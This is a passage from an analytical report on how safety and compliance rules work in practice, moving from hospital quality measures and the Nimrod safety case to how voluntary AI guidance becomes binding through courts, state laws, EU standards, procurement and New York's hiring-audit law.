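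Two plausible reasons explain why the checklist helped so much less in Ontario than in the pilot. Ontario's hospitals started with less than half the pilot's death rate, so a checklist had fewer mistakes to catch. And hospitals in a research study may take a checklist more seriously than hospitals ordered to use one by a ministry. Urbach and colleagues point out that, apart from the pilot, the studies that found large benefits combined the checklist with extensive team training or a much broader set of checks.

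The training explanation is weaker than it first appears, because 97 of the 101 Ontario hospitals used an educational programme or some other special measure to introduce the checklist. Those programmes may have been too limited to matter, or training may matter less than its advocates suppose. Hospitals that adopted the checklist early, presumably the keener ones, did no better than those that adopted it late. The mandate seems to have produced compliance but little change, and there is no convincing sign that it hurt patients.

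### The four-hour antibiotic target

A US target of giving pneumonia patients antibiotics within four hours of reaching hospital had more worrying side effects. It was based on two large studies of past Medicare patients, in which those who received antibiotics early were less likely to die. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, specified the target in *Initial Antibiotic Received Within 4 Hours of Hospital Arrival*, which cites the first study's finding of a 15 per cent relative reduction in deaths.

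In 2003 the Infectious Diseases Society of America advised doctors to start antibiotics for pneumonia within four hours. *Revised Empiric Treatment IDSA/ATS Guidelines for CAP*, an article for clinicians, recounts that the Joint Commission and the federal agency that runs Medicare turned this advice into a quality standard in 2004. Medicare cut payments to hospitals that did not report their scores, and some insurers tied bonuses to the scores themselves, so within about a year hospitals could hardly afford to ignore the advice.

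The score was a simple fraction:

score = pneumonia patients who got antibiotics within four hours ÷ all patients discharged with a diagnosis of pneumonia

The score leaves out patients who received antibiotics but turned out not to have pneumonia. Suppose 100 people arrive with a cough and a fever, and 20 of them have pneumonia. Doctors who wait for an X-ray before prescribing might treat 16 of the 20 in time and score 80 per cent. Doctors who give everyone antibiotics on arrival score 100 per cent, even though 80 people took the drugs needlessly.

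Two groups of researchers reported something like this in practice. *Misdiagnosis of community-acquired pneumonia and inappropriate utilization of antibiotics* (Kanwar, Brar and colleagues, 2007) compared patients admitted with a diagnosis of pneumonia in early 2003 and early 2005. The share who got antibiotics within four hours rose from 53.8 to 65.8 per cent. But the share whose final diagnosis was still pneumonia fell from 75.9 to 58.9 per cent, and average antibiotic use rose.

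Welker, Huston and McCue (2008), in *Antibiotic timing and errors in diagnosing pneumonia*, studied 548 patients from before and after the target for giving the first antibiotic dose tightened from eight hours to four. The share who met set criteria for pneumonia at admission fell from 45.9 to 33.8 per cent. The average time to first dose was 167 minutes before the change and 158 minutes after it, a difference that could be due to chance. The average was already well under four hours before the change, so the tighter target seems to have made diagnosis less accurate without speeding up treatment.

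Dale Bratzler, medical director of a healthcare quality foundation in Oklahoma, objected in American Medical News (2008) that Welker and colleagues had studied a single institution and had not shown a systematic problem. Friedberg, Mehrotra and Linder (2009), in *Reporting Hospitals’ Antibiotic Timing in Pneumonia*, looked for such a problem in 13,042 emergency visits by adults with respiratory symptoms, drawn from a nationally representative survey covering 2001 to 2005. Doctors diagnosed pneumonia in 10 per cent of these visits before public reporting began and 11 per cent afterwards, and gave antibiotics in 34 per cent before and 35 per cent afterwards. Neither difference was significant. High-scoring hospitals differed mainly in having shorter waits to see a doctor, for patients with and without respiratory symptoms, which is a real improvement in care.

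This is the best evidence on how widespread the problem was, but it has gaps. The survey could not show whether a diagnosis was correct, so missed and false diagnoses could both have increased without changing the overall rate. The researchers also could not tell which hospitals had payments tied to their scores. They mention an earlier study of hospitals that had volunteered for a payment scheme, which found that higher-scoring hospitals more often gave antibiotics to patients with conditions such as heart failure and asthma.

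The target probably distorted care in some hospitals, perhaps mostly where money depended on meeting it, but nobody has shown that it did so nationwide. Chassin, Loeb and colleagues (*Accountability Measures*, 2010) write that it "undoubtedly" led doctors to give antibiotics to people without pneumonia. This probably happened to some patients, but the statement doesn't establish how many.

There is less evidence that the target injured anyone. Kanwar and colleagues found no significant difference in deaths, though with 518 patients they could have detected only a very large one. Needless antibiotics can do harm. *Inappropriate Diagnosis of Pneumonia Among Hospitalized Adults*, a 2024 study of 48 Michigan hospitals, found that 12 per cent of patients treated for pneumonia had an inappropriate diagnosis, and that those who took a full course of antibiotics had more side effects from the drugs.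 But regulators had dropped the target years before that study came out, so doctors evidently misdiagnose pneumonia even without a deadline.

The expected benefit was doubtful too. *Evidence behind the 4-hour rule for initiation of antibiotic therapy* (2008) reviewed 13 observational studies and found that they did not confirm a reduction in deaths among stable patients. In the one study that followed patients forward in time and adjusted for the severity of pneumonia, those treated within four hours were more likely to die. Wachter and colleagues (2008) identified a likely flaw in the reasoning behind the target. Its designers had applied results from patients known to have pneumonia to patients who had no diagnosis yet.

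Correcting the four-hour target took a long time. In April 2007 the National Quality Forum, which endorses US quality measures, replaced it with a six-hour target because of "unintended consequences", according to a Medicare agency memo, *Change in Composition of the National Inpatient Hospital Quality Pneumonia Measure Set* (Poyer, 2008). Hospitals could now also leave out patients whose diagnosis was uncertain. But because the four-hour target was part of a payment programme, the agency could not retire it until it issued its next suitable payment rule in July 2008. Hospitals kept reporting against it until the end of that year, some 20 months after the Forum had dropped it. The six-hour version lasted until the end of 2011.

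### The sepsis bundle

Sepsis is an overreaction of the immune system to an infection, and it kills more than 350,000 people a year in the United States. In 2015 the Medicare agency introduced SEP-1, a bundle of steps for treating it. Staff must measure lactate (a chemical that builds up in the blood of very sick patients), take blood cultures, give broad-spectrum antibiotics within three hours of recognising possible sepsis, and give some patients large volumes of fluid. A hospital gets credit for a patient only if staff complete every step that applies. At first Medicare paid hospitals for reporting their results, but in August 2023 it announced that it would base payment on the results themselves.

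*The Effect of Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Management Bundle (SEP-1) Compliance* (Ford, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 17 studies of whether the bundle saves lives. Twelve compared patients who received the full bundle with those who did not. Five of the twelve found fewer deaths with the bundle, and seven found no significant benefit. The other five studies compared hospitals before and after SEP-1 began. Only one found an improvement, at a hospital that had started its own sepsis programme at the same time. All 17 studies were observational, and the reviewers judged that none had a low risk of bias.

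The best evidence for the bundle comes from a study of Medicare patients at more than 3,000 hospitals. After adjustment for differences between patients, the death rate was 5.7 percentage points lower among those who received the full bundle. The difference disappeared among patients with septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis. Ford and colleagues suspect that some of the overall difference came from which patients received the full bundle. Sicker patients need more steps, so staff are more likely to miss one.

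Another group tested this idea a month later, by reading the medical records of 590 patients at four teaching hospitals. CIDRAP's *Study casts more doubt on benefits of CMS sepsis bundle*, a news report from an infectious disease research centre, gives the results. Patients who did not receive the full bundle were older, had more illnesses besides sepsis, and more often arrived without a fever, which makes sepsis harder to recognise. They were more likely to die, but the gap closed as the researchers took account of these differences one group at a time:

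| Differences taken into account | Odds ratio for death with the full bundle |
|---|---|
| None | 0.60 (0.37–0.98) |
| Demographics and other illnesses | 0.71 (0.42–1.18) |
| Also the source of infection | 0.71 (0.43–1.20) |
| Also the severity of illness | 0.86 (0.50–1.49) |
| Also the complexity of the case | 1.08 (0.61–1.91) |

The last interval includes both a substantial benefit and a substantial harm, so this study is better at explaining why earlier results looked so good than at showing that the bundle is useless. An AI regulator who compares firms that comply with firms that don't could overestimate the benefit of compliance in the same way, since the compliant firms may be building simpler systems or may have been more careful all along.

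Before-and-after studies largely avoid this problem because they include every patient, whether or not staff followed the bundle. In the two that also accounted for existing trends, SEP-1 made no detectable difference. One covered 11 hospitals, where 4.0 per cent of patients died, compared with the 3.9 per cent expected from earlier trends. The other covered 114 hospitals and about 117,500 patients.

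SEP-1 changed how staff treated patients, so it was not box-ticking. After it began, they ordered more lactate tests and gave more broad-spectrum antibiotics, but there was no measurable effect on survival. If the extra treatment did nothing, complying with SEP-1 wasted effort. It could also be doing harm, because heavy use of antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria, and that harm would fall largely on future patients, whom none of these studies counted. In 2023 the Infectious Diseases Society of America and five other organisations asked Medicare to retire the bundle and judge hospitals by patients' outcomes. Several other medical societies and patient groups still support it, and credit it with making staff more alert to sepsis.

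### Safety work and the safety of work

Regulators and managers often keep such rules with little evidence that they work. Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, offer an explanation from workplace research. They define "safety work" as activities whose main purpose is to manage safety, such as audits, training and risk assessments, and the "safety of work" as the prevention of injury. Safety work may help prevent injuries, but managers also need it to convince customers, regulators and themselves that they are doing enough. Prevented injuries are extremely hard to measure, so managers rely on evidence of safety work instead. For example, Ontario's 98 per cent compliance figure shows only that hospitals reported using the checklist.

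Some researchers use the term "safety clutter" for safety work that doesn't make the work itself any safer. Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues studied it on American building sites in *Safety clutter* (2026). They held three day-long discussions with a panel of 29 construction safety professionals, and one researcher spent about 200 hours with crews on 11 sites. They define clutter as the wasted part of a safety activity, so even a useful activity can contain some. For example, a system for reporting near misses may be valuable overall but require people to enter the same details twice.

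The researchers divide clutter into two forms. Conditional clutter is waste that managers could remove by redesigning the activity. At one site, for example, a crew heard warnings about heat in three meetings on the same day for the same task. Pure clutter is wrong or out of date no matter how well people carry it out. Most of it began as a reasonable response to a real problem. After an accident, managers add a form or a training course, but they seldom have an occasion to remove one.

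One field leader complained, "I waste a lot of time, and it does not let me be onsite." Raheemy and colleagues argue that clutter takes time and attention away from serious hazards, but accept that nobody has yet shown that it directly causes serious injuries. Their study did not measure injuries, and people's opinions of a procedure are an imperfect guide to its value, especially when the accident it guards against is rare.

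The idea of clutter accounts for how useless work piles up inside an organisation, but not for why outsiders accept it. The American sociologist Lauren Edelman explained this by studying how employers responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination at work without spelling out what employers had to do to prevent it. Employers set up equal opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures. People came to see these as the normal signs of a fair employer, and judges increasingly accepted them as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. Edelman called such structures symbolic. She accepted that they could also do real good, but an employer could get the legal benefit whether or not they did. AI law is at a similar stage, with broad duties and few settled ways to meet them.

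Michael Power, a British accounting scholar, described a related problem in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors can rarely inspect everything an organisation does, so they inspect its systems of control instead, which gives managers a reason to build systems that are easy to audit. Power thought this could go wrong in two ways. Managers may set up separate paperwork that satisfies the auditor without changing the real work, or the audit may change the work itself, as staff concentrate on whatever leaves a record. The separate paperwork mostly wastes money unless somebody trusts it. Changing the work is more dangerous, because staff may stop doing something useful that leaves no record.

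Edelman's and Power's theories describe tendencies and don't predict how often a given rule will fail. Ontario's hospitals had an incentive to keep their compliance scores high and may have treated the checklist as a formality. Scotland's hospitals used much the same checklist, and deaths there fell.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister who led an independent review for the government, reported in 2009 that escaped fuel had most probably ignited on a hot air duct, a danger that had been present in the design for decades.

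Engineers had recently had a chance to find it while preparing the Nimrod's safety case, which Ministry of Defence rules required. A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use, and some AI developers have since adopted the idea. BAE Systems, which was responsible for the aircraft's design, wrote the Nimrod's safety case with a Ministry project team between 2001 and 2005. The defence company QinetiQ was supposed to check the work as an independent adviser.

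Haddon-Cave found the document full of errors. BAE Systems had presented its part as finished while 40 per cent of the hazards were still "open" and another 30 per cent "unclassified". QinetiQ approved the work without examining it properly, and the project team did not notice how much was missing. Haddon-Cave traced much of this to a shared belief that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe. People who believed that had little reason to look hard for hazards, and the exercise became paperwork.

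The finished safety case gave the Ministry false assurance about an aircraft with a potentially fatal flaw. It is less clear whether the crew would have been safer without one. The flaw was much older than the document, and the people responsible already trusted the aircraft, so the crash might well have happened anyway. But a finished safety case also gives managers a reason to stop looking, and this one used money and attention that could have gone to a proper inspection. Haddon-Cave considered it the best opportunity to prevent the accident, and one that was missed. He wanted safety cases to be shorter, easier to understand and written by the people who know the system best, but he did not recommend abolishing them.

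### What separates the successes from the failures

Chassin and colleagues proposed four conditions that a hospital rule should meet before regulators publish scores or pay hospitals for following it:

- strong research shows that the required step improves patients' outcomes
- the measure shows whether staff really carried out the step
- few other steps have to go right before the patient benefits
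- enforcing the rule has little or no chance of doing harm

By their count, 22 of the 28 main measures that the Joint Commission shared with Medicare in 2010 met all four. One success was the rule on beta-blockers, drugs that protect the heart after a heart attack. Between 2002 and 2009, the share of eligible patients who left hospital with a prescription rose from 87.3 to 98.3 per cent. Nearly every US hospital took part, so there was no comparison group to show how much of the rise would have happened anyway. The figures also measure prescriptions, not health outcomes, so the claim that patients benefited depends on earlier research into the drugs.

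The evidence best supports the need for strong research on outcomes. The four-hour target and SEP-1 both relied heavily on observational studies, and the promised reduction in deaths became doubtful once researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were. But Ontario shows that good early results are not enough.

Moderate evidence supports measuring the work itself. One of the measures that failed Chassin and colleagues' test covered the advice heart failure patients receive when they leave hospital. Good advice and follow-up can keep these patients from coming back, but the measure recorded only whether a clinician had ticked a box or otherwise documented the advice. Researchers found no relationship between a hospital's score and how many of its patients returned. By contrast, a record of each dose of a drug is harder to produce without giving the drug.

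The condition about later steps rests mostly on reasoning. Chassin and colleagues rejected a measure of whether heart failure patients had a particular test, because the test helps only if doctors then choose the right treatment and the patient gets it. Many requirements in AI frameworks would have trouble meeting that standard. A written AI policy, for example, protects people only if someone assesses a system under it, finds a fault, and has the authority and money to fix it.

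The four-hour target shows that a rule with a sensible aim can still have side effects, though the national data leave their size uncertain. Regulators could have detected these effects sooner with a balancing measure, a figure tracked alongside a target to check whether pursuing it causes harm elsewhere. They could have counted the patients who received antibiotics for pneumonia but turned out not to have it.

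The evidence that staff must believe in a rule for it to improve safety is suggestive at best. The Norwegian and Scottish results fit that idea, as does the Nimrod case, where nobody expected to find anything wrong. But the programmes that worked also differed from Ontario's in other ways, and the Nimrod is a single case.

Finally, somebody has to be able to change or withdraw a rule that isn't working. No study has tested whether regular reviews make rules safer, but the four-hour target shows the harm that delay can cause, and the building sites show how requirements accumulate when nobody removes them. Chassin and colleagues wanted regulators to have a formal process for learning from experience with each measure, which they wrote in 2010 was "largely absent".

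## How does voluntary AI guidance become something a firm must follow?

The four-hour antibiotic target started as advice to doctors, and about a year later hospitals could hardly ignore it. AI guidance can also become a de facto requirement, which a firm cannot ignore without legal or commercial loss even though no law commands it. A court may use the guidance to judge whether a firm was careful. Legislators may reward firms that follow it, and large customers or insurers may insist on it.

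### Negligence and industry custom

Someone injured by an AI system can sue for negligence without any special AI law. They have to prove that the developer, or the organisation using the system, failed to take reasonable care. Courts often look at what other firms do when deciding what was reasonable, and a written standard is a convenient record of what an industry considers good practice.

In most industries, though, custom does not settle the question as it usually has in malpractice cases. The leading American case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which tugboats without working radio receivers missed the weather forecasts and lost their barges in a storm. Tug owners commonly did without radios at the time, but the court still found this owner at fault. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that the court compared the cost of a radio with the value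 of the cargo lost without one.

Learned Hand, the judge who wrote the opinion, later expressed this kind of comparison as a formula. A firm is negligent if it leaves out a precaution for which

B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident it would prevent, and L is the loss if the accident happens. Suppose a $50,000 safety test would prevent an accident that has a 1 per cent chance of happening and would cost its victims $20 million. The expected loss is $200,000, which is more than the test costs, so a firm that skips the test is negligent even if all its competitors skip it too.

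A framework can therefore help either side. An injured person can point to it as evidence that a precaution was known and practical, even if few firms took it. A firm that followed the framework can cite this as evidence of care, but the court may decide that the whole industry was doing too little.

*Incentives or Obligations*, Fryc's article for the Future of Privacy Forum, describes two other uses of industry standards in court. One is in strict liability cases, where the injured person has to show that a product was defective or lacked a proper warning, but not that its maker was careless. Most American states let courts consider industry standards when deciding whether a product was defective.

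Courts also consider compliance with a standard when deciding punitive damages, which punish bad conduct. Compliance usually helps to show good faith, but courts have refused to credit it when manufacturers resisted a safer design to save money, or knew about a remaining danger and failed to warn people. A written record of a hazard that a firm never fixed could therefore expose the firm to punitive damages as well.

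### Have courts adopted the NIST framework?

Fryc also makes the much stronger claim that US courts already rely on NIST's framework and others like it to decide what counts as reasonable care. If so, the framework would be close to compulsory for any firm that someone might sue.

The article's evidence does not support this. In the section on litigation, Fryc writes only that courts "can" use such frameworks, and the article's rulings on the standard of care come from fields other than AI. In a case against a South Carolina school district, the court called evidence of industry standards "often highly probative". In a case against a cruise line, a federal court in Florida accepted advisory guidelines as evidence but described them as "not conclusive". Fryc does cite one AI case, against the chatbot company Character Technologies, but as an example of people suing over chatbots as defective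 products. Fryc names no ruling that depended on the NIST framework.

Kierans and colleagues also use the general principle behind the tugboat case to argue that voluntary AI standards already carry legal force. They are more careful about the NIST framework and call its legal weight "potential".

When a judge admits a guideline as evidence, the jury can still give it as much or as little weight as it likes. For the framework to define the standard of care, courts would have to treat a failure to follow it as something close to proof of negligence. That would be difficult because the framework is so general. It recommends measuring risks but does not specify which tests to run or what error rate is too high, so expert witnesses could easily disagree about whether a firm had followed it. A standard with a specific test and a pass mark would be more useful to a court.

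A firm would be unwise to ignore the framework, because it will probably appear as evidence in AI negligence cases. But if lawyers present that prediction to clients as settled law, firms may start treating the framework as compulsory before any judge does.

### State laws that refer to frameworks

Some US states have given frameworks a more definite legal role. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act bans certain uses of AI, such as deliberately encouraging people to harm themselves. It also offers firms an affirmative defence based on the generative AI companion to NIST's framework, or on another recognised framework.

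The Texas defence is narrow. A firm must substantially comply with the framework and also discover the violation through its own internal review. The defence applies when the state's attorney general enforces the Act, but it does not block an ordinary negligence suit. One advantage is that it rewards firms for finding their own mistakes, which may partly offset their fear that a court will use what they find against them.

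Montana's law, SB 212, covers AI that controls critical infrastructure. An organisation that deploys such a system must have a risk management policy that takes recognised standards into account, but it can depart from them.

California's SB 53 relies on disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and describe how they incorporate national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". A developer could use very little of these, but would have to say so publicly. It must also follow the framework it publishes, so SB 53 turns a company's voluntary promises into legal duties. The company can still loosen its framework if it publishes the change and gives a reason. New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to disclose how they handle outside standards.

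Colorado went furthest in requiring firms to follow AI guidance, but later replaced its law. Its 2024 AI Act required organisations that used high-risk systems to run a risk management programme in line with NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or a recognised equivalent. It also gave those that complied an affirmative defence. Critics called the Act too complex, a concern the governor had raised when he signed it. In April 2026 Elon Musk's xAI sued to block it. The attorney general agreed to hold off enforcement, and on 14 May the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189.

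The new Colorado law drops the risk management programmes and impact assessments, according to *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. An organisation that uses automated tools to help decide matters such as jobs, loans or insurance must tell people. If the decision goes against someone, the organisation has 30 days to explain it. That person can ask the organisation to correct inaccurate data and, where commercially reasonable, to have a human reconsider the decision. The privacy group EPIC complained that the legislature had removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

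These rules are due to apply from 1 January 2027, but the court order that paused enforcement of the old Act also covers its replacement. Enforcement was still suspended in October 2026, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026). Colorado's attorney general has said that his office will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while firms adjust. The US Chamber of Commerce objected that such a statement does not bind the attorney general later (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). Firms can plan around a defence written into law more easily than around this kind of statement.

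| State law | Role of outside frameworks | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Texas Responsible AI Governance Act | Compliance can support a defence | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Montana SB 212 | Policies for critical infrastructure must consider them | In force since 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers must publish how they use them | In force since 1 January 2026 |
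| New York RAISE Act | Developers must disclose how they handle them | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | The earlier mandate and defence are gone | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027; enforcement paused |

Fryc describes bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont that would offer developers a stronger reward, a safe harbour from product liability suits. To qualify, a developer would have to test its system in line with industry best practices and send the state attorney general a data sheet covering the system's training data, foreseeable risks and test results. Unlike the Texas defence, this would protect firms from suits by people their products injure, so a weak framework could leave some victims without compensation.

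### Federal attempts to override the states

Federal law can override, or pre-empt, state law. No federal statute had pre-empted the state AI laws by 29 November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The Trump administration has tried other methods. In December 2025 an executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. EPIC argues that neither the president nor the Commission has the power to pre-empt state law.

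Congress can override state AI laws. A bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. That could affect disclosure laws like those of California and New York. The bill would preserve laws that apply to everyone, probably including negligence law, so a firm would still have a reason to follow NIST's advice. In November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed "floor preemption", which would let stricter state laws stand and override only weaker ones. Congress has not passed either version, and Democrats take control of the House in January 2027.

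### Standards under the EU's AI Act

The European Union gives technical standards a more formal role through a "presumption of conformity". The European Commission asks the European standards bodies to turn the AI Act's broad requirements into detailed technical standards. If the Commission accepts a standard, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's *Official Journal*. Regulators must then presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the requirements it covers.

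Providers can choose another method, but they have to show that it satisfies the Act. For example, the Act requires the data used to train a high-risk system to be sufficiently representative. A provider that follows an accepted standard on data quality can point to the standard, and a regulator who disagrees needs evidence that something is wrong. A provider with its own method has to persuade the regulator that the method is good enough. This may take longer and cost more even if the method is better, so most firms will probably choose the standard.

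This pressure is still weak for high-risk systems, because the standards are late and the duties do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The European edition of ISO/IEC 42001 does not change this by itself. CEN's approval made it a European standard, but only a reference in the *Official Journal* creates the presumption of conformity.

The duties of companies that provide general-purpose models began earlier, in August 2025. Until there are accepted standards, these companies can use an official code of practice to show that they comply. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused. But refusing puts a company at a disadvantage, because the Commission has promised signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty.

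### Customers and insurers

A large customer can demand things that no legislature has required. *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) describes how the preferences of the US government, the largest customer, become conditions of doing business with it. At first, following a framework may only improve a supplier's score when officials compare bids. Once most bidders follow it, officials can require it and reject suppliers who don't comply.

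Tillipman gives two examples from computer security. FedRAMP, a programme for checking the security of cloud services, began as guidance to federal agencies. It soon became a practical condition of selling them these services, and Congress later wrote it into law. The Pentagon's cybersecurity certification for contractors grew out of a 2010 executive order on handling sensitive information, and is now a term of many defence contracts.

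Such conditions can also reach firms that never deal with the government. In 2026 the US Department of Energy began using a contract clause on "unbiased AI" that binds subcontractors at every level. Even without such a clause, a main contractor that falsely certifies compliance can face legal penalties, so it has good reason to demand the same promises from its suppliers. A company that sells a model to one of those suppliers may then have to meet federal requirements.

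FedRAMP and the Pentagon scheme show that voluntary guidance can become compulsory, but not how often it does. Both are well known partly because they became compulsory, while frameworks that agencies forgot are less likely to be cited. Industry can also resist, as contractors did when they narrowed the Pentagon's scheme and delayed it for years.

NIST's own cybersecurity framework, published in 2014, is a closer precedent, since the same agency wrote it and also called it voluntary. A 2017 executive order required federal agencies to use it, and in 2018 Ohio gave businesses that reasonably conformed to it, or to certain other standards, an affirmative defence in lawsuits over data breaches. Federal Trade Commission staff had pointed out in 2016 that a company cannot really "comply" with the framework, because it is a way of organising security work and not a checklist, so an Ohio court would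 have to work out what conformity means.

Insurers may add to the pressure. They cannot test every AI system they cover, so they may ask firms for evidence of good management and charge more or refuse cover without it. Kierans and colleagues cite nuclear power research, based on work with judges, lawyers and insurers, which found that documented governance can reduce an operator's liability and make insurance and finance easier to get. AI insurers may behave differently because they have much less experience of claims and, like malpractice insurers, may not charge careless customers more.

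### The voluntary framework for releasing new models

The sharpest dispute about what "voluntary" means concerns the most capable models. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It tells officials to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models".

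Developers can choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to select those partners. The law firm Fenwick notes in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that public release usually comes after that, so the public may wait longer than 30 days. The order bars reading this section as authority to require a licence or approval before release.

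Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Fable and Mythos models from the public. Access returned on 1 July. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI permission to release it broadly. Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but have not published it.

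In August, the Center for American Progress published *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, in which technology policy specialist Adam Conner argues that these steps add up to a licensing system. His October article on the legal website Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026), points out that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers or who has seen it. Conner believes the government now decides what standard a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can have it, and that companies comply because they saw what happened to Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also describes the order as creating "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime".

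Conner is persuasive about the events of June, when two leading developers changed their plans under government pressure. The evidence about the framework is weaker, because both episodes began before officials had finished it and the power to impose export controls comes from older law. Anthropic's case shows that the government can stop a release it considers dangerous, but not that it would punish a company merely for staying out of the framework.

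That distinction may not reassure a developer much. Tillipman adds that the main developers already sell to the government and want to sell more. Earlier in 2026 they had seen the government label Anthropic a supply chain risk after a contract dispute and order agencies to stop using its technology, although a court temporarily blocked both measures. OpenAI said within days of the June order that it would give the government early access.

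In one respect, developers may be worse off than under an open licensing system, where applicants can normally read the criteria and appeal against a refusal. Here the threshold is classified, and the order gives companies no rights they can enforce in court. Early testing could reveal a dangerous ability before criminals can use it, but the public would also have to wait longer for a useful model. No one outside the process can weigh that benefit against the delay while the framework remains secret.

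### Why firms favour what they can document

All these routes encourage firms to keep records, because outsiders have to judge how careful a firm was, and good engineering that leaves no record does little to persuade them. A jury may hear about a design decision years after the engineers made it. A firm that wants the Texas defence must prove that it complied with a framework. An official comparing bids may see little more than a form and some certificates.

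An invented example shows how this can distort a firm's choices. Suppose a firm expects its product to injure 10 people a year. Each of them sues for $1 million and has a 60 per cent chance of winning, so the firm expects to pay $6 million. It can afford one of two improvements, which cost the same:

| | Injuries | Chance of losing each case | Expected payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10 | 60% | $6.0 million |
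| Safer design, poorly documented | 7 | 60% | $4.2 million |
| Well-documented review programme | 9 | 40% | $3.6 million |

The firm saves $600,000 by choosing the review programme over the safer design, and two more people get hurt. The saving depends on how much weight the court gives the programme. If the programme cut the chance of losing to only 50 per cent, the firm would expect to pay $4.5 million, and the safer design would cost less. The legal reward for following a framework can therefore do harm if it is out of proportion to the injuries the framework prevents.

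The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US federal agency, collected public comments on AI accountability. One comment, included in its *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), warned of "liability-washing", in which companies pay for outside audits to escape liability. Kierans and colleagues see a related danger in research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, where serious problems persisted despite formal compliance because people overlooked uncomfortable knowledge. They still want more documentation, but they want it to cover how a firm dealt with its hazards as well as which rules it followed.

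### The case for making guidance harder to refuse

In the example above, the review programme still prevented one injury. If the firm would otherwise have done nothing, the legal reward for following the framework made people safer. This is the best argument for letting voluntary guidance become something firms must follow. Careless firms then have to do at least some of what careful firms already do, even if careful firms may gain little. Frakes's findings on doctors suggest that this approach can work if the framework's content is useful.

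Predictability matters too, because uncertainty can stop firms from using helpful systems. A trade association told NTIA that insurance companies had for years owned AI that could analyse images of car crashes, but had been afraid to use it because of liability. This is one industry's account of its own motives, but if it is accurate, a clear standard could have helped by setting out what insurers had to do before using the system.

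Records can also help people harmed by an AI system. NTIA notes that someone who loses a job or a loan because of an AI system may not know that a system was involved, let alone be able to prove that it was at fault. Test results and logs make it easier to bring a legal claim. They can also show that a firm acted responsibly, so they may lead to fairer decisions for both sides.

However, a framework makes the law predictable only if firms can tell what it requires and the text stays reasonably stable. NIST's framework is general and under revision. The Texas defence refers to the most recent version of NIST's generative AI document, so if NIST changes that document, a firm may have to change its practices to keep the defence, even though the Texas legislature has not voted on the change.

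## What has compliance with AI rules changed in practice so far?

The earliest evidence comes from New York City, which in 2023 began enforcing a law on bias in automated hiring tools. Two groups of researchers and the state's auditors have since examined what employers did. Research on companies that build AI is broader but weaker, because it consists mostly of interviews. There are only a few cases involving frontier developers, and most date from 2026.

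### New York's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores, ranks or screens candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

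The auditor works out how often the tool selects people of each sex and racial group, and compares each group with the most successful one:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The impact ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can comply with it while using a badly biased tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

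About four months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, asked 155 students to search for audits and notices to candidates as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers. The search and follow-up emails to the employers turned up 18 audits and 13 notices. The researchers found audits for only 14 of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York. The students did not apply for any jobs, so they would have missed notices that employers send only to applicants. The sample also leaned towards firms that hire Cornell graduates.

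The other employers did not necessarily break the law, which applies only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring process. An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law, has decided that the law doesn't apply, or has no such tool. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

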